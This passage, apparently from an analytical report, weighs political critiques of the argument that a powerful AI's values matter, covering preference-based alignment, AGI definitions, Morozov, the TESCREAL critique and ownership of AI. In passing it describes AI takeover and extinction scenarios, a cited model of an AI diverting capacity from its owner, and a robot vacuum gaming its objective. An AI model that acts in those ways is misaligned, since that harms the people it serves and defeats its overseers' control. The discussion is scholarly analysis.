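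The percentages need some caution. The reviewers report that they agreed about 85 per cent of the time, but their question-by-question figures average about 70 per cent. Agreement was around 85 per cent on preferences and utility maximisation, and close to half on whether a paper treats values as static. The choice of papers is a bigger problem. All four starting papers are about training AI with human feedback, and the reviewers say that utility maximisation is an inherent part of that method, so finding it in most of the papers that cite them is not very surprising. The sample also begins in 2016, too late to include Wiener, Good or Bostrom's original papers, so it describes a research field better than the value argument.

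A defender can reply that a utility function is only a modelling choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly agree, pointing out that almost any behaviour counts as maximising some utility function, even that of an "agent" that does nothing. A description that fits everything carries no political assumptions, but it also can't be used to predict danger. The defender still needs a reason from outside utility theory to expect particular goals.

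One possible reason comes from a 2025 study by Mazeika and others, quoted by Smart and colleagues, which found that language models conform more closely to the rules of utility theory as they become more capable. The reviewers ask whether this should surprise anyone, given how engineers train the models. Perhaps it shouldn't, but a critic who attributes the behavior to training still concedes that the models behave like economic agents.

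It isn't clear that engineers do train AI systems to learn people's preferences. To turn a text predictor into an assistant, developers typically show raters two answers to the same request and ask which is better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that the raters are judging whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not saying what they personally want. The system therefore learns the norms of a role, even though its developers describe the process as learning preferences. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (2026) still writes in a research brief that most widely used systems rest on the assumption that preferences track values, but it cites Zhi-Xuan and colleagues for this, so the brief isn't independent evidence.

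The choice of raters is also political. In one paper from the 2026 sample, the developers admit that they aligned GPT-3 with a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers". If most raters don't notice an antisemitic trope, a system trained on their majority judgement probably won't treat it as harmful.

This complaint is serious, but it has little to do with libertarianism. Preferentism's fourth thesis, in which one machine adds up everyone's preferences and maximises the total, describes a central planner. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attack it with arguments from Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, two leading free-market economists who held that no planner could gather and process enough information to run an economy. Using an economist's model doesn't commit anyone to trusting markets either. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an owner and an AI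 with conflicting objectives, and studies how market prices affect the AI's incentive to divert capacity that the owner has installed.

### What counts as intelligence

Critics can also look for politics in the definition of AGI. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) compared influential definitions and found that each depends on a view of what is worth building. They argue that this is unavoidable, because calling behaviour intelligent is partly a way of praising it. Smart is also the lead author of the 2026 review, so the two critiques aren't fully independent.

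The clearest example is OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". This definition treats other work, such as looking after one's own children, as less important. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar propose a test in which an AI must turn $100,000 into $1,000,000 within several months, which is strong evidence for the suspicion that technologists picture a superintelligence as a successful start-up.

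However, the value argument doesn't need either definition. A system that was hopeless at making money but very good at designing viruses would still have the kind of power the argument is about.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also examine individualism, the habit of treating intelligence as a property of one isolated person or machine. Most AI tests do this, since they give a single system a list of tasks to do alone. But Bostrom, they note, also describes firms, academic communities and even humankind as a whole as more or less intelligent. The charge that the argument imagines only lone individuals therefore doesn't apply to one of its main proponents.

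They find that the orthogonality thesis, which they rename the instrumentality thesis, depends on how one chooses to define intelligence. Another definition would include the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing. They would like people to consider building machines that can disagree with the goals they are given.

Redefining "intelligence" doesn't make the strawberry picker any safer. Bostrom uses the word to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. If critics want to reserve it for something wiser, he can call his machine "capable" and make the same argument. The critics' alternative also makes a machine's values more important, because a machine that can reject its owner's goals will do so on the basis of some values.

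The objection by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues works better against the claim that engineers alone should decide what to aim for. They say they regard value-laden assumptions as choices people can legitimately disagree about, not as flaws, and they want the people AI will affect to help make those choices.

### Whether alignment is a job for experts

Critics in the Marxist tradition make the most detailed case that the argument is technocratic. They usually target a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about AI risk. The letter's signatories warned of an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds. The critics argue that such warnings rest on three misconceptions.

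- **AI acts on a will of its own.** People have talked about new machines this way since at least the Industrial Revolution. Marx himself wrote of the factory's demonic power, and in the 1980s people spoke of home computers as if they were alive. Crediting a chatbot with intentions is much easier than studying its algorithms.
- **AI development is out of control.** Somebody always controls it, just not most people. Governments write national AI strategies, and the United States restricts exports of chips to China. The Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, is rushing to build Neom, a region full of automated services, partly to secure his own position. Even the speed is a choice that particular people make, as it was for Henry Ford.
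- **Better algorithms and better ethics can solve the problem.** If a powerful minority already controls AI, then everyone else needs a share of that control. In San Francisco in 2022, protesters stopped the police from deploying armed robots, and they didn't need a theory of alignment to do it.

The first point is probably right about many chatbot users, but the value argument doesn't require a machine with a will. The robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards had no will, and its owner didn't get the behaviour he wanted even though he had complete control over whether to build it. This is also a problem for the second point, because controlling whether and how fast people develop a technology is different from controlling what it does when it runs. The crown prince may make every decision about Neom, but its software could still do something he didn't intend.

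The third point is harder to answer. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Jeff de Kleijn and Antoine Fourmont-Fingal argue that AI turns questions about fairness and harm into questions about code and metrics, much as markets turn questions of value into questions of price. They argue that this takes those questions out of democratic politics. In the 2026 review, 91 per cent of papers named no particular group of people, which is some evidence for this. In another paper from that sample, researchers wrote that there was "no need to solve human values" before aligning a superhuman machine well enough to avoid catastrophe.

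Treating an AI's values as a technical problem may only describe a division of labour, though it sounds arrogant. If a parliament voted tomorrow on what AI systems should value, somebody would still have to work out how to make the systems follow the vote, so an institutional problem can have a technical part. Alignment researchers put less emphasis on how technical success would make the political part more urgent, since a method that made AI reliably obedient would give more power to whoever was giving the orders.

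Some researchers already work on both the design of AI and the institutions around it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that aligning individual AI agents won't be enough unless people also align the institutions that coordinate their use. One proposal is an intermediary that would negotiate with an AI company on behalf of thousands of users and pay the company according to how much those users benefited. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) go further. They argue that developing advanced AI within a growth-oriented economy makes existential risk worse, and they propose changing the economy by limiting resource use and treating AI as a commons. They also seem to think that the design of AI matters, since they want it to work like a tool instead of an autonomous agent, and to settle for good enough instead of optimising.

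The technocratic charge therefore succeeds against anyone who thinks engineers can settle what AI should value, or who accepts the priority claim without examining the institutions, but it doesn't affect the conditional claim.

### Morozov's "A.G.I.-ism"

In the New York Times essay *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, the writer Evgeny Morozov (2023) criticises an ideology he calls "A.G.I.-ism", whose followers regard AGI as inevitable and, once somebody has made it safe, as good for everyone. He considers it an offshoot of neoliberalism, the programme of privatisation, competition and deregulation that Margaret Thatcher defended by saying that there was no alternative.

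Morozov finds three neoliberal biases in it. The market bias is the belief that private companies do things better than public bodies. His example is Uber, which offered cities cheap rides that investors subsidised while they waited for self-driving cars. The cars didn't arrive, the investors wanted their money back, and fares went up, which hurt people who had come to rely on Uber instead of buses and trains. Morozov expects AGI companies to do the same to hospitals and welfare offices, raising prices once they depend on the technology.

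The adaptation bias is a preference for helping people cope with a bad situation rather than changing it. For example, a technology venture in Chicago offered subway riders rewards for avoiding busy times, because raising public funding for the subway seemed too difficult. Morozov sees the same bias in the worry of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about how quickly institutions can adapt to AGI. Morozov asks why institutions should only adapt when they could have their own plans for improving human intelligence.

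The efficiency bias gives efficiency more weight than social concerns. A university may quietly subsidise a Renaissance history class for a few students because it thinks the subject matters. That purpose rarely appears in the data, so an AGI told to fix the university might never discover it.

Morozov proposes a "Manhattan Project for culture and education" as an alternative. He argues that intelligence depends on libraries, scholarships and decent Wi-Fi as well as on what happens in people's heads, so a society that wants more of it could spend the money on those things.

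Walter Donway answered Morozov from the free-market side on Econlib, an economics website. Donway thinks that Morozov's real target is capitalism, not AI, and that an economic system shouldn't be judged by a few disappointing companies from the past decade or two. He argues that private enterprise has supplied transport, abundant food and life-extending medicines, which he considers more than minor adaptations. He blames the financial crisis of 2008 on cheap government money, not on free markets. He also says that no company in a free market can force its technology on a public institution.

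Donway is right that Morozov's examples are selective. Morozov lists companies that failed to save the world but doesn't compare them with public projects that also failed. But the point about force doesn't account for the passengers, who chose to use Uber and were still stuck when the price rose. Institutions can likewise become dependent through a series of voluntary purchases.

Donway's best point is about the label "neoliberal". He has seen no particular evidence that people who build and sell AI are more neoliberal than other businesspeople, and he notes that critics often accuse Silicon Valley of being too close to politicians. Morozov infers the ideology from similarities between what AGI's promoters say and what neoliberals say. The similarities are real, but they are weak evidence, since Alexander could use the same method to derive black holes from Einstein's fame.

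Morozov also may not be describing the value argument's proponents. The people in his essay want to build AGI and expect it to create abundance, while the argument's proponents are often frightened of it. He says that AGI "may or may not prove an existential threat" but does not pursue the question. The two most obvious supporters of the free market in this exchange also dismiss the value argument. Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist whom Morozov mocks for praising AI, insists that people own and control AI like any other technology, which is close to denying that a machine's own goals could matter. Donway treats the fear of a robot takeover as an old science fiction controversy.

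Whether AGI is inevitable does affect the priority claim, however. If nobody can prevent AGI, its values may be one of the few things people can still influence. If people can prevent it, whether to build it is an earlier and possibly more important question for governments. The four-line argument does not include the claim that AGI is inevitable, and Carlsmith gave its arrival a probability rather than assuming it. But people who treat "likely" as "unavoidable" make the machine's values look more important than the argument has shown.

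### What the worriers ask governments to do

Many people who make the value argument ask for state control of AI, which they might be expected to oppose if the argument carried libertarian assumptions. The signatories of the March 2023 letter, who included Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, asked companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't. That same month Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that this was far too little, and his own proposal was even less libertarian. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with international agreements to stop the work from moving elsewhere, and he said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

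Two months later, more than 350 executives, researchers and academics signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which most people expect governments to handle.

The demands also count against the charge that the argument treats AI as inevitable, because there is no point in asking for a ban on something nobody can stop. De Kleijn and Fourmont-Fingal call AI an ideological project, yet they cite Russell, one of the best-known proponents of the value argument, as an ally in warning against the assumption that AI is inevitable.

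This evidence has limits. People who sign open letters may not be typical of the people who hold a view. People aren't always consistent, so someone can want regulation while relying on a premise with libertarian content. Some early enthusiasts for superintelligence, the extropians, were libertarians. Companies sometimes ask for rules that suit them, so a request for regulation from an executive is weaker evidence than one from an academic. A worldwide ban that experts design and governments enforce would, if anything, support the charge of technocracy.

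Morozov's description still fits part of the field. Altman has said that AGI is probably necessary for humanity to survive, and OpenAI, which has taken billions of dollars from Microsoft, was trying to build it. Altman could accept everything Yudkowsky says about the goals of powerful machines and still reach the opposite conclusion about whether to build one. The value argument doesn't settle that disagreement, because it contains no premise about whether a company, a government or nobody should build the machine.

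## The TESCREAL critique

Altman and Yudkowsky disagree about whether anyone should build AGI, but the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres place them in the same movement. Gebru and Torres call it TESCREAL (pronounced "tess-cree-all"), after the initials of seven overlapping ideologies. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they coined the acronym while Torres was curating the magazine's series on modern eugenics. The last essay in that series, Torres's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, traces both the boosters and the doomers of AI to these ideologies.

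Gebru and Torres (2024) made the full case in the journal First Monday. To find out what beliefs drive people to build AGI, they examined the writings of leading figures, journalists' reports on who funded whom, and histories of eugenics. They concluded that the goal of building AGI descends from the eugenics movement. Bristow and colleagues report that some AI ethicists think this ancestry undermines the moral and intellectual legitimacy of alignment research. Gebru and Torres's argument therefore challenges people who fear AGI as well as people who want to build it.

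### Seven movements and one family tree

The seven movements are:

- Transhumanism: people should use technology to re-engineer their bodies and minds until they become "posthuman".
- Extropianism: a libertarian kind of transhumanism whose followers want intelligence, order and lifespans to expand without limit.
- Singularitarianism: self-improving AI will soon surpass people and change the world too fast for anyone to follow.
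- Cosmism: posthumans and sentient machines should spread through space and redesign the universe.
- Rationalism: a community around the blog LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded, whose members try to reason better and worry a great deal about AI.
- Effective altruism: people should use evidence and calculation to do the most good they can with limited resources.
- Longtermism: effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

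The writer Ozy Brennan calls cosmism a near-synonym for extropianism in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, and points out that the initials could spell REALEST without the C.

Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. Jaiswal (2025) describes both in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary with the same title as their paper. The first wave began with Francis Galton, who argued in 1869 that people inherit their abilities and that careful marriages could produce a highly gifted race. His followers wanted the "fit" to have more children and the "unfit" to have none. California sterilised people on these grounds from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used its programme as a model. The second wave came in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make it possible to improve people within a single generation, without controlling who married whom.

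Transhumanism connects the two waves. The biologist Julian Huxley, who named the movement in 1957, hoped that humanity would transcend itself by controlling heredity. He became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which retells the paper as a timeline, traces the movement from Huxley to the Extropy Institute, which Max More and Tom Morrow founded in 1988. Both Bostrom and Yudkowsky appear among the extropians. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000.

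Gebru and Torres also argue that the prejudices of the first wave survived. They cite 1996 messages from the extropians' mailing list in which leading figures ranked races by intelligence. They also cite later support in these circles for Charles Murray, whom Gebru and Torres regard as a scientific racist. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, has described an internal scoring system in which candidates lost points for an IQ of 100 and could gain them only for an IQ above 120.

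Some ideologies in the bundle are more closely linked to eugenics than others. Huxley was both a eugenicist and a transhumanist. Effective altruism is harder to trace to Galton, because its founders started with global poverty. It belongs in the bundle mainly because of the people its leaders knew and the causes they took up later. In *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry, Torres also traces the movement to nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism, which makes eugenics look less like its only source.

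### People and money

Gebru and Torres have better evidence that the same people and funders appear repeatedly. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, secured money from the billionaire Peter Thiel after the 2010 Singularity Summit. Thiel had also given Yudkowsky's institute more than $1.6 million. Jaan Tallinn, another donor to these causes, also invested in DeepMind.

OpenAI began in 2015 with a pledge of $1 billion from Musk, Thiel, Altman and others, and Open Philanthropy, the main effective altruist funder, later gave it $30 million. Anthropic, which former OpenAI executives founded in 2021, raised $704 million within a year. Of that, $500 million came from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who later committed a major fraud.

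Sources hostile to Yudkowsky for other reasons confirm some of this. *The end is nigh* (2025), a review in The Spectator Australia, credits him with helping to introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, and adds that Altman called him "critical" in the decision to start OpenAI. Both companies are trying to build AGI, which Yudkowsky wants to stop.

These connections show that believers helped to found the leading companies, but they are weaker evidence about what keeps the companies going. ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, and the prospect of profit is enough to explain why Microsoft then reportedly put $10 billion into OpenAI. Gebru and Torres accept that many people work on AGI without sharing these beliefs, and claim only that the ideologies drive the race. That is plausible for the early years, when few ordinary investors were interested in AGI.

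### Testing a machine that has no particular job

The paper's other main argument is about engineering. Engineers normally test a product against a specification of its purpose and operating conditions, but nobody has such a specification for AGI. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook describes it as a universal algorithm for acting in any environment, while Peter Voss, who claims to have helped coin the term, asks for a computer that can match the thinking of a smart, educated human. Since nobody can list every environment or every task, Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody can design tests to establish what such a system should and shouldn't do, and they call it "unscoped and thus unsafe".

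Their main example is Galactica, a language model that Meta released in 2022 and advertised as able to summarise academic papers, solve maths problems and more. Users got it to write authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects including crushed glass and antisemitism, and Meta withdrew the public demo after three days.

General systems also need so much data that their builders are less likely to know what is in it. LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images used to train image generators, went offline in December 2023 after child sexual abuse material was found in it.

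Gebru and Torres recommend building systems for defined tasks instead, such as detecting a crop disease or translating one language. They add that the race for AGI makes such systems harder to fund. The chief technology officer of Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, said investors had walked away because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made his company obsolete, although the big models perform poorly in those languages.

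An AI system with no defined purpose would be hard to test even if every extropian had opposed eugenics, and people with no interest in the history of these ideologies have noticed the same difficulty. A researcher who discusses AI testing on Lawfare says that a system with a specific purpose can undergo the equivalent of a crash test, whereas developers of general models don't know who will use them or for what. In an opinion piece for AlgoSoc, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology calls a safe frontier model an oxymoron. He argues that more reliable software isn't necessarily safer, because safety also depends on where and how people use it.

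Governments have decided to test general systems anyway. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) describes how the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to evaluate them for "systemic risks", and how several national safety institutes run their own evaluations. A tester can find out whether a model will explain how to make nerve gas without listing everything else the model can do. But a test that finds no danger provides little evidence about uses nobody thought of.

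The tests are also fairly poor at present. *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* argues that they lack scientific rigour and proposes borrowing methods from social scientists, who have long had to measure vague concepts. Those methods would improve the tests, but the tests would still be incomplete. So Gebru and Torres go too far if they mean that testing a general system is useless, but they are right that no set of tests can certify it as safe for every use.

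Their engineering argument also supports the position of the people they criticise. One premise of the value argument is that a powerful AI won't have good goals by default, and builders who can't test a system thoroughly will struggle to discover that its goals are bad. Cohen, Kolt and Bengio, writing in Science, want laws to deal with the prospect of AI systems that "cannot be safely tested". Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists who worry about AI catastrophe, could accept nearly all of this part of the First Monday paper.

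Gebru and Torres propose a different remedy from alignment researchers, who try to give a powerful general system good goals. They would rather nobody built such a system. Gaining power would not help a crop-disease detector do its task, so the question of what it values hardly comes up. A clearly defined task does not guarantee safety, since LaCroix's predictive policing system had one and still did harm. But a society that built only narrow systems would avoid the situation the conditional claim is about, and one can recommend this without any theory of what AGI's builders secretly believe. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) objects to the goal on mostly different grounds, arguing that pursuing it has left researchers quarrelling over what they are trying to build.

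### Paradise, doom and the word "safety"

The seven movements matter to the value argument because Gebru and Torres think that people who fear AGI and people who race to build it both expect a machine so powerful that it will bring either paradise or extinction. In this view, the machine will cure disease and abolish poverty if its values match ours, and kill everyone if they don't. Gebru and Torres call these outcomes "two sides of the same coin" and compare them to the heaven and apocalypse of a religion.

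Torres has written in an article that accelerationists and effective altruists have "more or less identical" visions of the future, though accelerationists want to build AGI as fast as possible and effective altruists are more cautious. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, quotes the passage.

*Whose Safety?* (2026), which draws on Gebru and Torres, argues that fear of extinction makes people want to build AGI first instead of deterring them from building it. Musk fits this pattern, since he signed the letter calling for a pause in March 2023 and launched his own AI company, xAI, within months. Yudkowsky moved in the opposite direction. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, he started out trying to build AGI himself, then realised that it might be deadly, and his warnings about its power proved "intoxicating" to other people who wanted to build it.

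On this account, the language of safety helps a few companies gather power. A company that says AGI will be deadly in the wrong hands can present itself as a safety organisation that can be trusted to build it, collect money and talent, and treat complaints about its existing products as minor beside the survival of humanity. Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour to label descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters, and Gebru and Torres argue that talk of a godlike machine makes it easier to overlook them. Whether the companies really profit from such talk depends on facts about lobbying and money.

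Someone who joins the race out of fear, though, has to believe that a powerful AI's values will matter enormously, that somebody will build one soon regardless, and that her own company is more careful than its rivals. Only the first belief is part of the value argument. Yudkowsky holds it and wants a worldwide ban, because he doesn't think any company is careful enough. The third belief is probably the main reason a frightened person becomes a competitor, and it is the hardest to defend, since every company in the race presumably believes it about itself.

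### Torres reads *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence would kill everyone and call for a worldwide ban on research that might produce one. The magazine Arc reports that Yudkowsky puts the odds of doom at 99.5 per cent and Soares at above 95 per cent.

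Torres (2025), in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, thinks the most important thing about Yudkowsky and Soares's book is what it leaves out. Their institute wrote in a footnote to a 2024 report that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic". Torres infers that Yudkowsky and Soares want superintelligence as soon as someone can control it, because they expect it to bring immortality, uploaded minds and the settlement of space. Torres therefore thinks the book's title should include the words "in the near future".

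Torres also thinks the word "extinction" misleads readers. Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out whether or not posthuman descendants live on, from final extinction, in which our species dies out and leaves no successors. On Torres's reading, Yudkowsky and Soares count posthumans as part of humanity and object only to final extinction. Torres argues that the controlled superintelligence they hope for would end our species, as an uncontrolled one would, and calls the controlled outcome "digital eugenics" because it would replace people instead of improving them.

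The Truthdig essay supports this with remarks by Yudkowsky. He told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he wasn't concerned about being replaced by a better organism, only that the replacement might not be better. He said he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun, but added that nobody faces this choice. He also wondered whether it would be ethical to have an ordinary human child once people could have a transhuman one, and compared doing so to deliberately having a severely disabled child.

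The remark about children is the best evidence in the essay for a link with eugenics, since Yudkowsky ranks possible people by ability and concludes that the lower-ranked ones perhaps shouldn't be born. It doesn't show that he is indifferent to the deaths of people who already exist. In the same conversation he said he could see the case for letting a living person choose eternal youth without any upgrades to the brain, which would be odd if he wanted that person gone. Our species would end whether everyone gradually chose to become something else or a machine killed everyone, but only the second involves killing. Torres expects unmodified people to be sidelined and eventually eliminated in Yudkowsky's utopia. That could well happen, but predicting it doesn't show that Yudkowsky intends it.

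The charge of concealment is only partly fair. *Book Review*, a favourable review, openly adds the missing qualification to the book's title, limiting its claim to present conditions and something close to current techniques. The institute itself published the report in which Torres found the remark about tragedy. Still, someone who joins the campaign because she never wants a superintelligence to be built would probably like to know that its leaders do want one eventually.

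Torres also raises an objection unrelated to eugenics, which is that Yudkowsky's predictions have been wrong. In 1996 he predicted that the singularity would come in 2021, and he once expected nanotechnology to kill everyone by 2010. These errors are a good reason to distrust his dates, but less of a reason to reject the claim that a powerful AI's goals would matter if one were built.

### Is it one creed?

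Brennan agrees with Torres that the acronym names a real set of shared assumptions. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop, while Andreessen thinks people who delay it are responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon get very strange, that AI is among the most important technologies, and that minds descended from ours can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem to a medieval peasant to agree about nearly everything. The acronym helps outsiders, who will find the argument about AI hard to follow if they don't know these assumptions.

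But Brennan thinks Torres treats shared assumptions as a shared creed. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Many rationalists and effective altruists speak of "getting off the crazy train", meaning that they refuse to follow an argument to a monstrous conclusion, and they differ on where to stop. One of them may work on preventing engineered pandemics while giving a fifth of her salary to buy malaria nets.

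Gebru and Torres partly answer this in their paper by saying that not everyone who works towards AGI holds these views. That answer fits the engineers at OpenAI better than it fits Brennan's effective altruist, who belongs to one of the seven movements but rejects some of the others.

Brennan argues that the real disagreement is about facts. Torres objects that longtermists care more about trillions of unborn people than about the living and would neglect climate change as a result. Brennan replies that most victims of climate change haven't been born yet either. The philosopher Toby Ord, a founder of effective altruism, estimates a one in a thousand chance that climate change will cause human extinction. Anyone who took both that estimate and longtermism seriously would have to consider banning aeroplanes, at least for a while. Longtermists don't campaign for this because they think AI is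 much more likely to kill everyone. If they changed their minds about how likely these risks are, their priorities would change even if their philosophy stayed the same.

That is mostly right, but Brennan goes too far in adding that the philosophy isn't really relevant. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill wrote in 2019 that one could often evaluate actions while ignoring their effects over the first hundred or even thousand years. Someone who believes this will rank a small risk of extinction above a large, certain harm to living people. Others may disagree with that ranking even if they accept all the same probabilities.

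Brennan also turns the charge of utopianism on Torres, who has called for slowing or completely halting technological innovation. Brennan points out that for most of history only half of all children lived to 15, while 96 per cent do today, and that premature babies need machines to keep them alive. These are good objections to ending innovation, but they don't show that Torres is wrong about effective altruists. Brennan's objection about enforcement is harder for Torres to avoid. Torres condemns Yudkowsky for being willing to enforce a ban on AI by military strikes, but also supports a ban, perhaps a permanent one, and Brennan can't see how anyone would enforce it without a threat of force. The 2025 essay repeats the demand for a permanent ban but doesn't explain how it could be enforced without such a threat.

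James Hughes and Eli Sennesh attack the acronym from the left in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Sennesh is a neuroscience researcher. They think the critics have bundled several philosophies together and blamed the bundle on a cabal of Silicon Valley elites, as a conspiracy theory would. They also argue that if the left treats life extension or human enhancement as reactionary because billionaires like it, the billionaires get to decide what the future looks like. Hughes and Sennesh want a left futurism that corrects the faults of these philosophies and offers a future whose benefits everyone shares. *Are we living in fast times?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Bungacast with both men, contrasts this with "bourgeois futurism".

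Defenders of the acronym answer that people can notice an overlap without believing in a conspiracy. Most of the seven labels fit Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who have never hidden this, and the funding is public record. The connection with eugenics also has some basis. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses raising human intelligence through genetic selection of embryos. Philosophers call this sort of proposal liberal eugenics when parents choose freely, without state coercion.

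The word "liberal" matters because the worst thing about California's programme was that the state sterilised people against their will. Gebru and Torres think the difference is smaller than it looks, because both kinds of eugenics rank people by intelligence. Liberal eugenics does seem to have inherited that ranking from the earlier kind, but it didn't inherit the coercion.

Hughes and Sennesh are therefore wrong if they mean that the overlaps are invented, but they have a point about what a critic can infer from them. Some futurists are left-wing, so enthusiasm for changing human beings doesn't show what someone's politics are. A critic can also trace anyone's ideas to earlier movements. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, published on an effective altruist forum, traces Gebru and Torres's own talk of utopia and apocalypse to early twentieth-century Christian arguments about the millennium.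 This history may be as accurate as the one Gebru and Torres give, but neither history by itself refutes Bostrom or his critics.

### Does the value argument need longtermism or transhumanism?

Someone who cares only about people alive today, and not about anyone unborn, can still think it worth preventing a superintelligence from killing everyone. About eight billion people are alive, so if that person puts the chance at 1 per cent, the expected number of deaths is 80 million. That is more than sixty years of road deaths at the rate Stross gives.

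Longtermism makes a difference when the probability of disaster is tiny. If it is one in a billion, the expected number of deaths among people alive today is eight, and someone concerned only with them would do better to work on road safety. But Bostrom has estimated that the universe could hold 10<sup>58</sup> future digital people, and a billionth of that is still 10<sup>49</sup>. A longtermist who simply multiplied the numbers would put AI ahead of almost everything else, however unlikely the disaster. This reasoning deserves much of the suspicion it gets from critics, though most people who make the value argument don't use it, because they, like Carlsmith, think the danger is far greater than one in a billion.

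Carlsmith's sixth premise does contain a longtermist idea, humanity's long-term potential. Without it, the other five premises still end with nearly all of humanity permanently losing power, which most people would regard as bad enough on its own.

Longtermism, which Torres considers very dangerous, is also an argument for developing AI more slowly. Someone who cares only about the living might accept some risk from AI in exchange for an earlier cure for cancer, because many of the living will die before a cautious programme finishes. A longtermist has more reason to wait, since a few decades' delay is negligible compared with the whole future.

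Transhumanism is even easier to leave out, because the conditional claim is equally true whether or not people ought to enhance themselves. Of the four assumptions Brennan lists, the argument depends on some form of the first, since a machine must be able to do what human minds do, and on AI being important. It doesn't depend on the future getting strange soon or on anyone settling space.

Transhumanist beliefs also don't reliably lead to fear of AI. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* is strongly transhumanist. It expects something smarter to replace today's humanity and regards these successors as grandchildren, yet it rejects Yudkowsky's call to stop.

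Some people who distrust the whole movement accept milder versions of the value argument. In Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence*, Ethan Zuckerman complains that doomers and accelerationists distract people from more important questions, but he also thinks that the people whose worldview ends up in ChatGPT and similar systems could have a lasting influence. He worries about which people AI includes and excludes, not about extinction.

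Torres provides the best evidence that the argument doesn't depend on these ideologies. In the review of Yudkowsky and Soares, Torres agrees that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably annihilate everyone by default, perhaps as people destroy ant colonies when they build a road, though Torres doesn't think anyone is close to building such a superintelligence. Torres has rejected longtermism and transhumanism and doesn't want humanity replaced, but still accepts the main premise that makes the value argument frightening.

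Yudkowsky and Soares think that alignment is possible in principle, but Torres doubts that anyone could keep control of a system that constantly rewrites itself. Torres quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares the search for permanent safety to the search for a perpetual motion machine. If that is right, alignment research is hopeless and the only sensible policy is never to build a superintelligence. But it also means that it wouldn't matter whether the public or Musk owned the machine, because Torres expects annihilation whoever builds it.

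## The claim that ownership and control matter more than machine values

The ownership-first critique is the view that who owns and controls AI matters more than what the machine values. Critics who hold this view can accept that a powerful system's goals shape outcomes. They still put ownership first because they expect whoever owns the system to choose its goals. Their argument doesn't depend on tracing anyone's beliefs to eugenics or explaining what billionaires unconsciously fear.

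Senator Bernie Sanders brought this view to Congress in June 2026 with a bill that would give the American public a half stake in the country's largest AI companies. Newsday reported that Altman and President Donald Trump had both recently been interested in a public stake in AI, though Sanders wanted to go much further.

### The argument from ownership

In outline, the argument runs:

1. AI systems are property.
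2. Their owners decide what to train them for and where to use them.
3. Owners' interests differ from those of workers and the public.
4. So where those interests conflict, AI will serve its owners.

Alignment researchers ask whose values an AI should follow. If ownership and control matter more than the machine's values, property law has already settled that question by giving the owner control of the system. The argument also gives people a reason to worry about alignment succeeding. An owner will probably withdraw a system that misreads an instruction to cut the payroll, but every competitor will want one that follows it perfectly, and the job losses could spread.

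Long before anyone called machines intelligent, they could do harm by working well. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, the lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick retells an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner. In the 1950s the University of California, Davis, developed a mechanical tomato harvester, which was very productive but so expensive that only the richer growers could afford it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and about 32,000 jobs disappeared. If the machine had been worse at picking tomatoes, more of the small growers would probably have stayed in business.

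The first premise is true in law. The second is less certain, because an owner who decides what to train a system for may not get to decide what it ends up valuing. Owners can also lose control to a government. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz mention that the US government recently forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline. Anthropic still owned Fable but couldn't offer it to customers, so a government can evidently have a good deal of control over a model without owning any of the company.

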